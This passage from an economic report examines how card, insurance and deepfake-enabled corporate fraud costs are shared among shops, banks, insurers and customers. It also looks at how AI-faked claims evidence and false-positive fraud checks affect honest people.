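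On a $100 purchase, that component is worth 5 cents, almost exactly what large issuers lost to fraud per $100 in 2023. The Merchants Payments Coalition argues in *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* that shops "prepay" for fraud through fees and then absorb half the losses. The coalition lobbies for shops, but the arithmetic supports its claim for these cards. Shops lose 8.8 cents directly, and the 5 cents in fees brings their total to 13.8 cents, or 78% of all debit fraud losses, before any shop changes its prices.

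Because the cap is fixed, an issuer whose fees are near it cannot charge shops more when fraud rises, and it keeps the savings when fraud falls. The Federal Reserve proposed a lower cap in 2023, but financial industry groups have asked it at least six times to withdraw or delay the change, according to PPC Land's *Banks profit six times their costs*.

US credit cards have no such cap. In June 2026 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement over these fees between Visa, Mastercard and millions of merchants, which Law360 valued at $200 billion (*$200B Visa, Mastercard Swipe-Fee Deal Gets Initial Approval*). Retailers' lobbyists objected within hours, and analysts expected an appeal (Adams, 2026, *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants*).

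Shops can recover fees and chargebacks by raising prices. Most charge the same price however the customer pays, so people who use cash help to pay for card fraud even though their own payments are not exposed to it. *Who Gains and Who Loses from Credit Card Payments?* (Schuh, Shy and Stavins, 2010) estimated that the average cash-using US household subsidised card users by $149 a year. That figure reflects card rewards and all merchant fees, so fraud accounts for only a small part of it.

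Banks have other ways to recover losses, such as charging more for accounts or paying less interest. A bank with £10 billion in deposits could recover £5 million of refunds by cutting its savings rate by 0.05 percentage points, which would cost someone with £10,000 in savings £5 a year. Few savers would connect that £5 with fraud, and researchers would struggle to separate the effect of fraud from other reasons for a change in interest rates. A bank can also close accounts that look risky or refuse to open them, which harms honest people who are turned away in a way that price indexes don't measure.

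### What fee caps reveal about pass-through

The US debit cap took effect in October 2011 and exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Researchers can therefore measure some of these responses by comparing banks that lost revenue with similar banks that did not.

Mukharlyamov and Sarin made this comparison in *The Impact of the Durbin Amendment on Banks, Merchants, and Consumers* (2019). They estimated that the amendment's cap cost banks about $6.5 billion a year. At the affected banks, the share of basic current accounts without a monthly fee fell from 60% to 20%, and the average fee rose from $4.34 to $7.44 a month. The balance that customers needed to avoid the fee rose by about a quarter, so the charges fell most heavily on people with little money in their accounts.

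The evidence on merchants is weaker. Wang, Schwartz and Mitchell (2014), in *The Impact of the Durbin Amendment on Merchants*, surveyed 420 merchants in 26 sectors. Two thirds saw no change in their debit costs or did not know of one. About a quarter said their costs had risen, particularly on small purchases, for which the networks had previously charged less than the new cap allowed. Fewer than a tenth said their costs had fallen. Many merchants with higher costs raised prices or restricted debit card use, while few with lower costs cut prices or eased restrictions.

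If shops treat fraud costs in the same way, customers will pay more when fraud rises but gain little when it falls. This is uncertain because the survey recorded what merchants said they did rather than the prices they charged. The cap was also a single large change that banks could anticipate, whereas fraud costs rise gradually, by a few cents per $100. And the cap applied only to large banks, while a general rise in fraud also affects their smaller rivals, which should make the cost easier to pass on.

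Neither study isolates the effect of fraud. That would require detailed price records from similar banks or shops, only some of which had experienced a rise in fraud. Without such a study, any figure for how much of the cost of fraud is passed on to customers is inferred from how other costs are passed on.

### Seven pence on a £100 purchase

Suppose fraud costs 7 basis points (0.07%) of card spending, or 7p for every £100 spent. Who ultimately pays the 7p depends on who bears it first and how much of it each firm passes on.

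| Case | Shopper pays | Shop's owners pay | Bank's owners pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop bears the cost and passes on all of it | 7p | 0p | 0p |
| Shop bears the cost and passes on half | 3.5p | 3.5p | 0p |
| Bank bears the cost, then bank and shop each pass on half | 1.75p | 1.75p | 3.5p |

A household that spends £15,000 a year on cards would pay £10.50 towards fraud under full pass-through, or £5.25 if shops passed on half the cost. If a fifth of a shop's sales are in cash and it charges everyone the same price, full pass-through adds 5.6p to every £100 purchase. Card users then pay 1.4p less than the cost of fraud on their own purchases, and cash users pay 5.6p towards fraud on other people's.

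AI would account for between about 0.14p and 1p of the 7p if it caused 2% to 15% of card fraud, the range that seemed most likely for payment fraud as a whole in 2025.

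## How does fraud change the price and terms of insurance?

Banks and shops usually meet the cost of a fraud first and try to recover it later. Insurers instead charge customers in advance for the fraud they expect, because they have to set prices before they know what claims will cost. For household policies, this is mostly claims fraud, in which someone invents or exaggerates a claim or supports it with false evidence. Companies can also buy insurance against being deceived, although it may cover only a small part of what they lose.

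### From claims to a premium

An actuary works out insurance prices from past claims, starting with how often customers claim and how much the average claim costs. Suppose a car insurer's records contain 10 honest claims a year for every 100 policies, at an average of £2,800 each, or £280 per policy. The records are old by the time new policies begin, and repair bills keep rising, so the actuary adds a yearly increase, called a trend. At 3.5% a year for two years, £280 becomes £300.

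The insurer also expects to pay £9 per policy on fraudulent claims that it fails to detect, and to spend £6 on investigations. Its costs so far are £315. If commission, administration and profit take 25% of the premium, the £315 has to fit into the other 75%:

**premium = (claims + investigation) / (1 − share for other costs and profit)**

The premium is therefore £315 / 0.75, or £420. If both fraud and investigation costs double, it rises to £440.

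| Per policy | Before | After fraud and investigation double |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | £300 | £300 |
| Undetected fraud | £9 | £18 |
| Investigation | £6 | £12 |
| Other costs and profit | £105 | £110 |
| Premium | £420 | £440 |

Fraud and investigation cost £15 more, but the premium rises by £20 because the formula sets other costs and profit at a fixed percentage of the premium. That is realistic for a broker's commission, but an insurer's rent doesn't rise with fraud. If other costs and profit stayed at £105, the premium would be £435. Either way, doubling fraud raises the price by less than 5%. Customers should pay most of that increase if every insurer faces the same rise in fraud.

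Fraud that an insurer detects before paying adds to its investigation costs but not to its claims costs. An insurer that spends another £2 per policy and stops another £5 of fraud per policy can cut its premium by £3. Record amounts of detected fraud may therefore benefit honest customers, depending on how much more fraud people attempted.

### Why prices react late

A fake claim that the insurer accepts looks the same in its records as an honest one. The actuary in the example would see only the £309 total, not the split between £300 of honest claims and £9 of fraud. If better fakes doubled the £9, the total would rise by 2.9% to £318. More expensive spare parts or a wet winter could cause the same increase.

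The increase also takes time to reach customers. Suppose that fakes start getting past an insurer in January 2026. The insurer waits for most of the year's claims to settle, reviews its prices in spring 2027 and introduces new ones that July. A customer who renewed in June 2027 pays nothing extra until June 2028. Some insurers adjust their prices far more often, but they also need settled claims to set them. Until prices cover the extra claims, the insurer's owners bear the loss.

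Insurers can also raise prices too far. If the rise from £309 to £318 happens only once, the insurer should plan for about £318 plus ordinary inflation. An actuary who mistook the 2.9% rise for a new annual trend and projected it two years ahead would allow for almost £337. Averaging the trend over several years reduces this error, but it also delays the insurer's response when fraud does keep growing.

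The same uncertainty affects loss reserves, the money insurers set aside for claims they still have to pay. The law firm Debevoise's briefing *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out that insurers estimate reserves partly from past experience. Undetected AI images would make that experience a poorer guide.

### When is a claim worth checking?

Insurers could reduce undetected fraud by checking more claims, but every check costs money. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a simple version of this problem, in which one person suffers a loss of uncertain size and the insurer can learn the size only if somebody pays to verify it. Under the best contract with a fixed checking rule, small losses stay uninsured because sharing them isn't worth the cost of proving them. This is one reason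 policies have an excess (or deductible), which is the amount of a loss the customer bears before the insurer pays.

Townsend also found that checking claims at random can work better than a fixed rule. The threat of a check can deter people even if the insurer checks only some claims. Suppose a false claim pays £1,000 if it succeeds and costs the claimant £1,000 in legal penalties if the insurer catches it. If the insurer checks half of all claims, a claimant who cares only about the average outcome gains nothing by making a false one. If convincing false evidence costs £200 to produce, checking 40% is enough. When AI cuts that £200 to almost nothing, the insurer has to check about half.

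The £200 is an example of what *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) calls costly state falsification, in which claimants spend resources to avoid detection.

Insurers usually choose which claims to investigate by looking for warning signs, or red flags, rather than at random, and they send suspicious claims to specialist investigators. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) proved in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* that the cheapest strategy is to investigate every claim above a certain level of suspicion and pay the rest routinely. Claimants can't fully control which flags their claim raises, so the checks still look random to them. The insurer also has to investigate some claims where it expects the investigation to cost more than it saves, because those investigations discourage other people from cheating.

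An insurer's threat to investigate claims is hard to sustain. If the threat deters all fraud, every investigation finds an honest claim and wastes the insurer's money. The insurer is then tempted to stop investigating, customers can work this out, and fraud returns. In *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, Picard (1996) showed that honest customers end up worse off when an insurer can't make its threat credible. In extreme cases, the whole market shuts down.

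How much fraud remains depends on when checking pays for itself. In a model by Bourgeon and Picard (2012), in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*, fraud settles at the level where the insurer neither gains nor loses by checking one more claim. If the insurer always pays honest claims in full, their equations reduce to:

**fraudulent share of claims = cost of a check / payout**

If checking a claim costs £100 and the payout is £1,000, 10% of claims are fraudulent. If the insurer has to send someone to inspect the damage because of AI images, and a check then costs £300, the share rises to 30%. Suppose one customer in ten has a genuine loss each year. Honest claims then cost £100 per policy, and the total cost per policy, including fraud and checks, rises from £111 to £143.

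The cost of making a fake does not appear in this formula. In the model, cheaper fakes lead insurers to check claims more often, but fraud becomes more common only if fakes also become more expensive to expose.

The percentages are too high to use as forecasts because the model assumes that everyone would cheat if it paid. Dionne and colleagues' version is more realistic because it includes people whose conscience stops them. Insurers can also make their threats more believable by building a reputation for toughness. Picard suggested in 1996 that a shared agency could bear the cost of checks, and British insurers already fund an Insurance Fraud Bureau that investigates organised fraud. But a rise in the cost of checking should still increase fraud and premiums.

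Fraud may also make insurers stricter about small print. Bourgeon and Picard argue that insurers cut payouts on technicalities, even when they don't doubt the customer's honesty, because this lets them recover some of the cost of checks that find no fraud. If a check on an honest £1,000 claim lets the insurer cut the payout by £50 on average, the share of claims that must be fraudulent to justify a £100 check falls from 10% to just over 5%. Customers get less reliable cover in exchange for less fraud. In the model, insurers would have no use for these cuts if they could commit to their checks in advance.

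### Small claims that nobody inspects

By the same formula, small claims are the easiest target for fraud. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims for £400 each and can check a claim for £60. If 5% of them are fake, paying them all loses £20,000, while checking them all costs £60,000. An insurer that looks only at its own costs would therefore tolerate fraud in up to 15% of these claims before checking them all.

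Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race* warns that low-value claims often go through with little human review, and that fraudsters know the thresholds. It gives the example of a claim for $4,999 on a policy capped at $5,000. Criminals can now also tailor the evidence to the claim, with damage photos, repair invoices and contractors' assessments that agree with one another.

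*UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* (Rosanes) describes one such claim in Britain, for £1,000. Someone copied a picture of a van from a business's social media page, used AI to add a crack to the bumper and claimed for the repair. The insurer, Allianz, caught the attempt. It would be hard to justify having an employee check a £1,000 claim against other people's photographs by hand.

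Claims involving only one party may be more exposed to fraud than car accident claims. Moynihan's *Deep Fakes* cites a product director at Verisk, which sells fraud-detection software, who said the greatest opportunity for fraud lies in claims for homes and belongings, because there is usually no other driver or witness to contradict the story. A customer with a real water leak might add mould to photographs of expensive clothes and produce matching receipts.

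Insurers can respond by making checks cheaper. Debevoise suggests asking for several photographs from different angles, or having the customer film the damage live while an employee directs the camera. If a video call cuts the cost of a check from £60 to £20, checking the £400 claims pays for itself once 5% are fake, although it also takes up honest customers' time. Insurers can also raise the excess. An increase from £250 to £500 removes many small claims, but a customer with a genuine £450 loss then gets nothing.

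Penalties also affect whether fraud is profitable, especially when customers exaggerate real losses. Suppose a customer with £500 of real damage edits a photograph and claims £900. If the insurer rejects the whole claim when it spots the edit, the customer risks £500 to gain £400, so the attempt is unprofitable if the chance of being caught is above about 44%. If the insurer still pays the genuine £500, the customer risks nothing. Many policies allow total rejection, but Debevoise says insurers often pay the undisputed part when they can't firmly prove fraud, partly because the customer could sue them for bad faith. Better fakes make fraud harder to prove, so more exaggeration may go unpunished even when the insurer suspects it.

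### What British insurers detect

The Association of British Insurers (ABI) reports that insurers detected 98,400 fraudulent claims in 2024, up 12% from 88,100 the year before. Their value rose only 2%, to £1.16 billion. Motor insurance accounted for 51,700 of the cases and £576 million of the value. Exaggerated losses, the most common type of fraud, came to £466 million.

These figures put the average detected fraud at about £11,800, down from £12,900 in 2023. The average could have fallen because more people were trying smaller frauds with easy editing tools, or because insurers had started checking smaller claims. It is still many times larger than the small claims that insurers tend to pay without inspection. This may be more because insurers concentrate their checks on larger claims than because fraud is concentrated there.

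Aviva (2026), one of Britain's largest insurers, detected 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. It called this total a record, but it was the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought in July 2025, so comparing it with earlier totals would exaggerate the growth. Excluding Direct Line, the value of detected motor fraud still rose 39%, and home insurance fraud rose 15%.

Aviva says that fraudsters are moving from staging collisions to exaggerating the cost of damage, repairs, hire cars and injuries. AI is more useful for exaggerating costs than for staging collisions, since an edited photograph needs no second car or accomplice. Aviva also says it is seeing more AI-generated images and altered documents, especially in motor claims, but does not say how many.

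These totals can't simply be added to premiums, because insurers did not pay for most of the fraud in them. The totals also don't measure the fraud that insurers did pay for. An insurer that stopped checking claims would report no detected fraud while its losses rose. According to Rosanes, the ABI estimates that fraud adds about £50 a year to the average policyholder's premium. That would be 12% of a £420 premium, compared with about 5% in the worked example. The article gives no method for the estimate, so it is unclear how much of the £50 is undetected fraud and how much is the cost of investigation.

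### Where the $308 billion figure comes from

The most often quoted figure for the cost of insurance fraud in the United States is $308.6 billion a year, from a 2022 report by the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud. The coalition put this at $932.63 per American, or $3,750.52 for the average family, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Study finds insurance fraud costs at a record $308.6 billion annually*.

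Property and casualty insurance, which covers cars, homes and liability, accounts for only $45 billion of the total. Life insurance accounts for $74.7 billion, and Medicare and Medicaid, the government health programmes for older and poorer Americans, account for $68.7 billion.

Jay Feinman, an insurance law professor at Rutgers, found in *Misinformation About Insurance Fraud* (2024) that the coalition's researchers had calculated the $45 billion by multiplying insurers' claims costs of $450.8 billion by 10%. The 10% came from interviews in the late 1980s, in which claims adjusters gave their opinion of how common fraud was. The researchers collected no new data on the amount of fraud. For car theft, they counted $7.4 billion of thefts as insurance fraud, whether or not the owner was involved.

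Feinman prefers evidence from Massachusetts, where insurers must report suspected fraud to a state bureau. In 2022 they referred 3,513 cases. The bureau accepted 1,514 for investigation and sent 160 to prosecutors. An earlier ten-year study by Richard Derrig, who worked for the bureau, found about 25 suspected frauds for each one that could be proved. At that ratio, if 10% of claims looked suspicious, fraud could be proved in 0.4% of claims.

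Applying 0.4% to the same $450.8 billion gives $1.8 billion, compared with the coalition's $45 billion. The lower figure understates the cost because insurers also pay for fraud that nobody can prove. But the gap is so wide that nobody could use either figure to detect a modest increase caused by AI. The coalition's total also leaves out insurers cheating their customers, which Feinman thinks should get more attention.

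Descriptions of the $308 billion figure have become less accurate as others have repeated it. *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud* (Hever, 2026), a Forbes article, describes the whole amount as money that insurers lose and puts the effect on premiums at about $700 per family, less than a fifth of the coalition's figure for the cost to a family. Articles that quote the number beside warnings about AI may be right about the direction of fraud, but the coalition published its report in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

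### How much does AI add to premiums?

Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 300 managers and executives in the US insurance industry, mostly about fraud using altered photographs, videos and documents. Almost all (98%) agreed that AI editing tools were increasing this kind of fraud, and 66% believed that it often or very often went undetected. Only 32% felt very confident about spotting deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people or events. Some expected customers to be affected over the next three to five years, with 35% predicting higher premiums and 45% predicting stricter demands for proof.

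Verisk sells tools for detecting such fraud, and its survey collected opinions rather than case counts. The finding that 99% of insurers had encountered altered documents means little on its own, because it would include an insurer that had seen only one doctored receipt.

In a companion survey of 1,000 consumers, 36% said they might slightly alter a photograph or document to help a claim, even if the insurer's rules forbade it. Only 13% thought it acceptable to create a photograph of damage that never happened. The 36% probably includes many people who would brighten a dark picture, which wouldn't cost an insurer anything.

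There is better evidence that people struggle to recognise fakes. The consultancy Milliman tested whether people could tell real photographs of damaged cars from ones altered with AI. *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud* reports that their accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Niels van der Laan, a partner at Milliman, told the Dutch Association of Insurers that results did not differ significantly between people with and without experience of AI and fraud detection.

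The test shows that looking at a photograph is a poor check, but it doesn't show that half of all fake claims succeed, because an employee handling a real claim also has other evidence, such as the customer's history and the repairer's estimate. The result supports the idea that AI raises the cost of checking, since insurers that can't trust a photograph need a video call, a visit or better software.

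The reinsurer Gen Re, which insures other insurers, estimates that US cases of AI-enhanced fraud rose from fewer than 20,000 in 2022 to more than 80,000 in 2025. Insurance Thought Leadership, which reports the estimate, doesn't explain how Gen Re reached it. The 2022 figure seems high, because most people had no access to convincing image generators until the last few months of that year. *Generative AI rewrites the playbook on insurance fraud* (Araullo, 2026) covers an analysis by Gen Re and the National Insurance Crime Bureau that describes how criminals sell fake identity documents for as little as $5, but it doesn't include the case count.

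Even 80,000 cases would make up a small part of insurers' claims costs. If each cost $10,000 and insurers paid every one, the total would be $800 million. That is less than 0.2% of the $450.8 billion in claims costs that the coalition used, or under $2 on a $1,000 premium. The true cost could be much higher if most AI-assisted fraud goes unnoticed, as the managers in Verisk's survey believe.

In the worked example for Britain, fraud and its investigation make up £20 of the £420 premium. If AI caused between 2% and 15% of that £20, the range that seemed most likely for payment fraud in 2025, it would add roughly 40p to £3 a year. AI may affect claims fraud differently, because photographs are often the main evidence for a claim but play little part in most payment scams.

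Filed insurance rates could provide more direct evidence. In many US states, insurers have to send proposed rates to a regulator and justify them with claims data. A filing that gave AI-enabled fraud as a reason and put a figure on it would be far more informative than a survey. Actuaries would find it hard to write one because insurers record undetected fakes as honest claims. AI's effect may already be part of the general trend in filings that never mention it. Insurers' public statements are more cautious than the headlines around them. Allianz's head of financial crime told Rosanes only that undetected fraud "could affect premiums for genuine customers".

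### When a company is the one deceived

Companies face a different problem when a fraudster tricks their own staff into sending money. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had suspected an earlier message, but found the call convincing and sent the criminals about $25.6 million. Thiel's *Deepfakes Put Insurers in Deep Water* uses the case to show how poorly existing insurance fits this kind of loss, though it doesn't name the victim and describes it as a financial organisation.

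A deepfake loss might be covered by crime insurance, which traditionally pays when someone steals a company's money, or by cyber insurance, which mainly pays for the consequences of computer attacks, such as data breaches and ransom demands. Thiel lists other possibilities, including policies that protect directors from lawsuits, and notes that no single rule determines which policy covers the loss. The company may not learn which policy applies, if any, until it files a claim.

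How much insurance covers can depend on whether an employee approved the payment. Insurers often set a high limit for losses when a hacker breaks into a company's systems and moves money, but a much lower one for "social engineering", in which a fraudster persuades an employee to send it. Crime policies may also exclude money that staff hand over voluntarily, even if they were tricked. US payment law makes much the same distinction for consumers.

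Mississippi Silicon, an American metals producer, lost a case over the distinction between computer transfer fraud and social engineering, in which criminals trick people into making payments. In 2017 its staff received emails that appeared to come from a regular supplier and gave new bank details. They sent just over $1 million to the criminals. The company's policy with Axis Insurance covered up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering. Axis paid the smaller amount, which left about 90% of the loss uninsured. A federal appeals court sided with Axis in 2021 because the larger cover applied only to transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent, and its own employees had approved these payments.

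A deepfake call makes the same problem more expensive. If a company with a $250,000 limit for social engineering lost as much as Arup did, its insurer would pay about 1% of the loss and the company would bear the other $25.35 million.

Even cover up to the low limit may require staff to confirm any new payment instructions by calling a number already on file. Such a call would probably have exposed the fraud at Arup, because the criminals controlled the video meeting but not the finance chief's own phone. The condition therefore excludes many of the losses a company could most easily have prevented. If an employee trusts a familiar face on a screen and skips the call, the company can lose both the stolen money and the insurance payout.

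Insurers have reasons to keep this cover narrow. One is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will bear the loss. A company with full cover might skip tedious payment checks. Insurers also find it hard to tell whether an employee was deceived or was helping the criminals, so verifying a claim can be expensive. A single loss can also be very large. Thiel values the cyber insurance industry at $15.3 billion, so sixty fully insured losses the size of Arup's would equal a tenth of that.

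Some insurers now name deepfakes in their policies. Thiel reports that Coalition, a cyber insurer, sells cover specifically for deepfake incidents, and that Chubb has added them to its endorsement (an amendment to a standard policy) for social engineering fraud. Naming deepfakes can settle whether a fake video call counts as a fraudulent instruction, especially if the original wording mentions only emails or letters. It doesn't necessarily raise the limit or remove the requirement to call back, so a company with deepfake cover could still bear most of a large loss.

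The size of the limit also affects who bears the loss. An insurer can spread a covered loss across other companies' premiums. An uninsured loss affects one company but not its competitors, so most of it should fall on that company's owners, or on its creditors and staff if the loss is large enough to threaten the business.

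## What do fraud checks cost honest people?

A phone call of a few minutes would probably have exposed the fraud at Arup. Banks and shops check ordinary customers too, usually with software, and each check costs far less than a call. But when fraud is rare, most of the payments these checks stop are honest. The earlier example assumed that one payment in a thousand was fraudulent, and the real rate is usually much lower.

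Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its check catches 80% of frauds but wrongly stops 0.5% of honest payments. The bank would stop 80 frauds and about 5,000 honest payments, or more than 60 honest payments for each fraud.

Actual fraud rates are about this low. In the first half of 2023, 0.015% of payments on cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, or 150 in a million, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. For bank transfers the rate was 0.003%, or 30 in a million. The same check would stop about 200 honest bank transfers for each fraud.

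### When is a payment worth stopping?

Suppose the bank's software gives a payment a probability *p* of being fraudulent. Stopping a fraud avoids a loss *L*, and stopping an honest payment does harm *c*. On average, then, stopping the payment saves *pL* and does (1 − *p*)*c* of harm. The saving is larger when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

**stop the payment when p > c / (L + c)**

If a typical fraud takes £500 and a wrongly stopped payment does £10 of harm, a check does more good than harm only when more than 10/510, or about 2%, of the payments it stops are frauds. In the example above, 80 of the 5,080 stopped payments are frauds, or 1.6%, so the check does slightly more harm than good. It would be worth running if each wrongly stopped payment did less than £8 of harm.

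A bank may set a different line because it counts different costs. If wrongly stopping a payment costs the bank only £2 in staff time and lost fees, its line is 0.4%, and it will stop many payments that its customers would rather it let through. If the law doesn't make it refund scam victims, *L* is close to zero for the bank and it has little reason to stop scams. Compulsory refunds change that, and were a significant driver of UK payment firms' action against scams, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation*. Courts face a similar trade-off when they make honest parties pay to prove that their exhibits are genuine.

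The rule also shows why honest people have more payments stopped when fraud becomes more common. A fixed check stops about the same number of honest payments whatever the base rate, but a bank that follows the rule has to keep changing its check. Suppose it sorts the million payments by their warning signs:

| Warning signs | Honest payments | Frauds at first | Frauds after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
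| New payee, large sum, unfamiliar device | 1,000 | 40 (3.8% of the group) | 80 (7.4%) |
| New payee, large sum | 3,000 | 36 (1.2%) | 72 (2.3%) |
| All other payments | 995,900 | 24 (0.002%) | 48 (0.005%) |

At first, only the top group is above the 2% line, and the bank stops 1,000 honest payments. After fraud doubles, the middle group is above the line too, and the bank stops 4,000 honest payments, even though honest customers are behaving as they did before.

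Better disguises can instead lead a bank to stop fewer honest customers' payments. If criminals learned to avoid the warning signs, so that only 15 of the original 100 frauds were in the top group, the chance of fraud there would fall to 1.5% and the bank should let those payments through, although more frauds would succeed. AI can increase the number of attempts and improve the disguises at the same time, so we can't tell from theory alone whether honest people will face more refusals. They will if their bank insists on catching the same share of frauds as before.

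### Good orders that shops turn away

Online shops can apply the same rule to orders. In the earlier example of $200 headphones that cost the shop $180, accepting a fraudulent order loses $180 and rejecting an honest one loses $20 of profit. The break-even chance of fraud is 20/200, or 10%, which equals the shop's profit margin. A shop with a 3% margin should reject any order with more than a 3% chance of fraud, so it will turn away many more honest buyers than a shop with high margins. Chargeback fees lower the threshold, and the risk of losing a regular customer raises it.

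Shops that decline an order rarely learn whether the buyer was honest, so it is hard to measure how many good orders they reject. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) uses merchants' own estimates, from a survey of 1,278 people who manage payments or fraud for online merchants in 37 countries, carried out in November and December 2025. About 65% put their false positives (good orders rejected as fraud) at 2% to 10% of orders, mostly towards the lower end. In 2012, Anderson and colleagues assumed that a competent shop turned away good orders worth 2% of sales.

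More merchants than a year earlier estimated 2% to 5%, and fewer estimated 2% or less. Visa's *Why payment success rate is now a fraud metric*, an article that promotes the company's fraud tools, treats this as proof that false positives are rising. The survey report says only that they may be rising. The latest survey deliberately included more merchants from Europe and Latin America, which could account for some of the change.

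The merchants' estimates are probably rough. On average, they said 3.5% of their orders were fraudulent, more than 200 times the rate on European cards. Online orders are riskier than card payments in general, and some merchants may count refund abuse as fraud, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

A 2015 study by the research firm Javelin, described in Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says*, found that 33 million US adults, about 15% of cardholders, had at least one payment wrongly declined in a year. The study estimated the lost sales at $118 billion, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud. The lost sales come to almost $3,600 per person affected, which seems too high for purchases people actually gave up. Javelin's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* reported a much lower share for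 2017, about one in 15 consumers, though consumers are a wider group than cardholders.

Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) put the worldwide cost of false declines at $213 billion in 2025 and forecast $297 billion by 2029. The consultancy also notes that many cardholders use another card after a decline. The shop then still makes its sale, and the bank that declined the payment loses a fee. Even when the sale is lost, the shop loses only its profit, not the full price. Comparing the value of declined orders with the value of stolen money therefore exaggerates the harm of false declines, probably by a lot.

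Surveys of shoppers avoid some of this guesswork, but they can count payments declined for reasons other than suspected fraud. PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation* reports that the share of consumers who had a payment declined in the previous month rose by 15% between November 2024 and November 2025, and rose most among the young. These figures include people who had too little money in their account.

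### Proving who you are

Strong customer authentication, which EU law has phased in since September 2019, is the best-documented fraud check that nearly everyone has to pass. People paying online must usually prove their identity in two ways, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. The European Commission's *Review of Directive 2015/2366/EU* (2023) found 70% to 80% less fraud on online card payments that went through this process than on those that did not. The two groups of payments also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check.

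The Commission's contractor estimated that the checks cost more than €5 billion to introduce and reduced fraud by almost €1 billion a year. At that rate, they would pay for themselves in a little over five years. This calculation leaves out honest people who tried to buy something and couldn't.

In the first half of 2021, when the extra identity check was still new, about 22% of card payments in web browsers and 53% of those in apps failed at that step, according to card network data cited by EMA (2022), an electronic money trade body that wanted looser rules. The consultancy CMSPI estimated a failure rate of 26% in August 2021, which included technical faults as well as customers who gave up (The Paypers, *CMSPI releases SCA economic impact assessment August 2021 analysis*).

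CMSPI calculated that a 26% failure rate lasting a full year would put €82 billion of sales at risk, more than 40 times the value of fraud in the euro payments area in 2018. The comparison again sets the full value of sales against stolen money, and it assumes that early technical problems would last all year. Some of the failed payments must have been attempts by thieves who didn't have the code.

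Forter (2026), which sells fraud screening to online shops, says that most European merchants lose significant revenue because of how they handle authentication, and that those that handle it well have improved their completion rates by 1% to 7%. It also says that the clothing retailer ASOS cut its authentication challenges by 83% and kept failures to 3%. These are a seller's figures, but they suggest that much of the friction comes from how shops apply the rules.

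Authentication does little to protect a customer who has been deceived, because the right person is entering the code. The EU's banking regulator and the European Central Bank concluded that strong authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed to stop, but that manipulation of payers is growing (EBA, 2025). Total payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although it stayed at around 0.002% of the value of payments. If AI mainly helps criminals persuade people, requiring more codes will inconvenience honest customers without stopping much of the new fraud.

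Many companies ask people opening an account to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and software then compares the two faces. Some add a liveness check, which looks for signs that the camera is filming a real person instead of a picture or a deepfake.

The US General Services Administration tested five commercial identity-checking systems on about 4,000 people. The best system rejected 10.5% of genuine users and the worst rejected 53.1%, according to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective*. The testers called these rejections false negatives because the software missed a true match, but for a bank they would be false positives because it would be treating honest applicants as impostors.

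A company that bought the worst system would turn away half its honest applicants unless an employee reviewed the rejections. Customers cannot tell which system is checking them, and the testers gave the products code names.

### Who fails the checks

Error rates varied between demographic groups in some systems. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that one system wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than other participants. Another worked better for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders than for everyone else. Two of the five systems performed about equally well for all groups, so this kind of unfairness is avoidable.

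Every participant in the test had an identity document to photograph. The results therefore leave out people who can't begin the process because they have no accepted document. Migrants are probably among the worst affected, although the test didn't compare people by nationality. A foreign passport, a short address history and regular transfers abroad are normal for many migrants, but a bank's software may treat them as warning signs.

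Older people, disabled people and those without smartphones have more trouble with payment authentication. The European Commission acknowledged this in its 2023 review and proposed making payment firms offer methods that all their customers can use. These groups are also likely to suffer more when a payment is refused. Someone with only one card, for example, may have to travel to a branch instead of trying again in seconds with a second card or a phone. The harm *c* in the stopping rule is therefore larger for them, and a bank that uses an average value of *c* will stop their payments too readily.

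### Delays, closures and slower claims

A bank that is unsure about a payment can delay it instead of refusing it. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) explains that UK firms may now hold certain payments for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect an APP fraud and need more time to contact the customer. A delay usually does less harm than a refusal, so the stopping rule justifies it on weaker suspicion. If a delay does £2 of harm and the possible loss is £500, the rule justifies delaying the payment when the chance of fraud is above 0.4%. But if a house purchase falls through because the deposit arrives three days late, the harm could be thousands of pounds.

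Closing an account does more damage than stopping a single payment, because it can interrupt wages, rent and bills. Suppose a bank suspects that a customer's account will be used for £5,000 of fraud. If wrongly closing it would do the customer £1,000 of harm, the bank should close it only when the chance of fraud is above about 17%. If the bank instead counts only its own £100 of lost profit as the harm from a wrongful closure, it will close the account when the chance is above about 2%. At that threshold, up to 49 of every 50 people who lose their accounts could be honest.

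New UK rules require firms, with some exceptions, to give customers 90 days' notice and a clear explanation before closing an account. This reduces the harm by giving customers time to open another account or challenge the decision. The rules may help less when a bank suspects fraud, depending on how widely firms use the exceptions.

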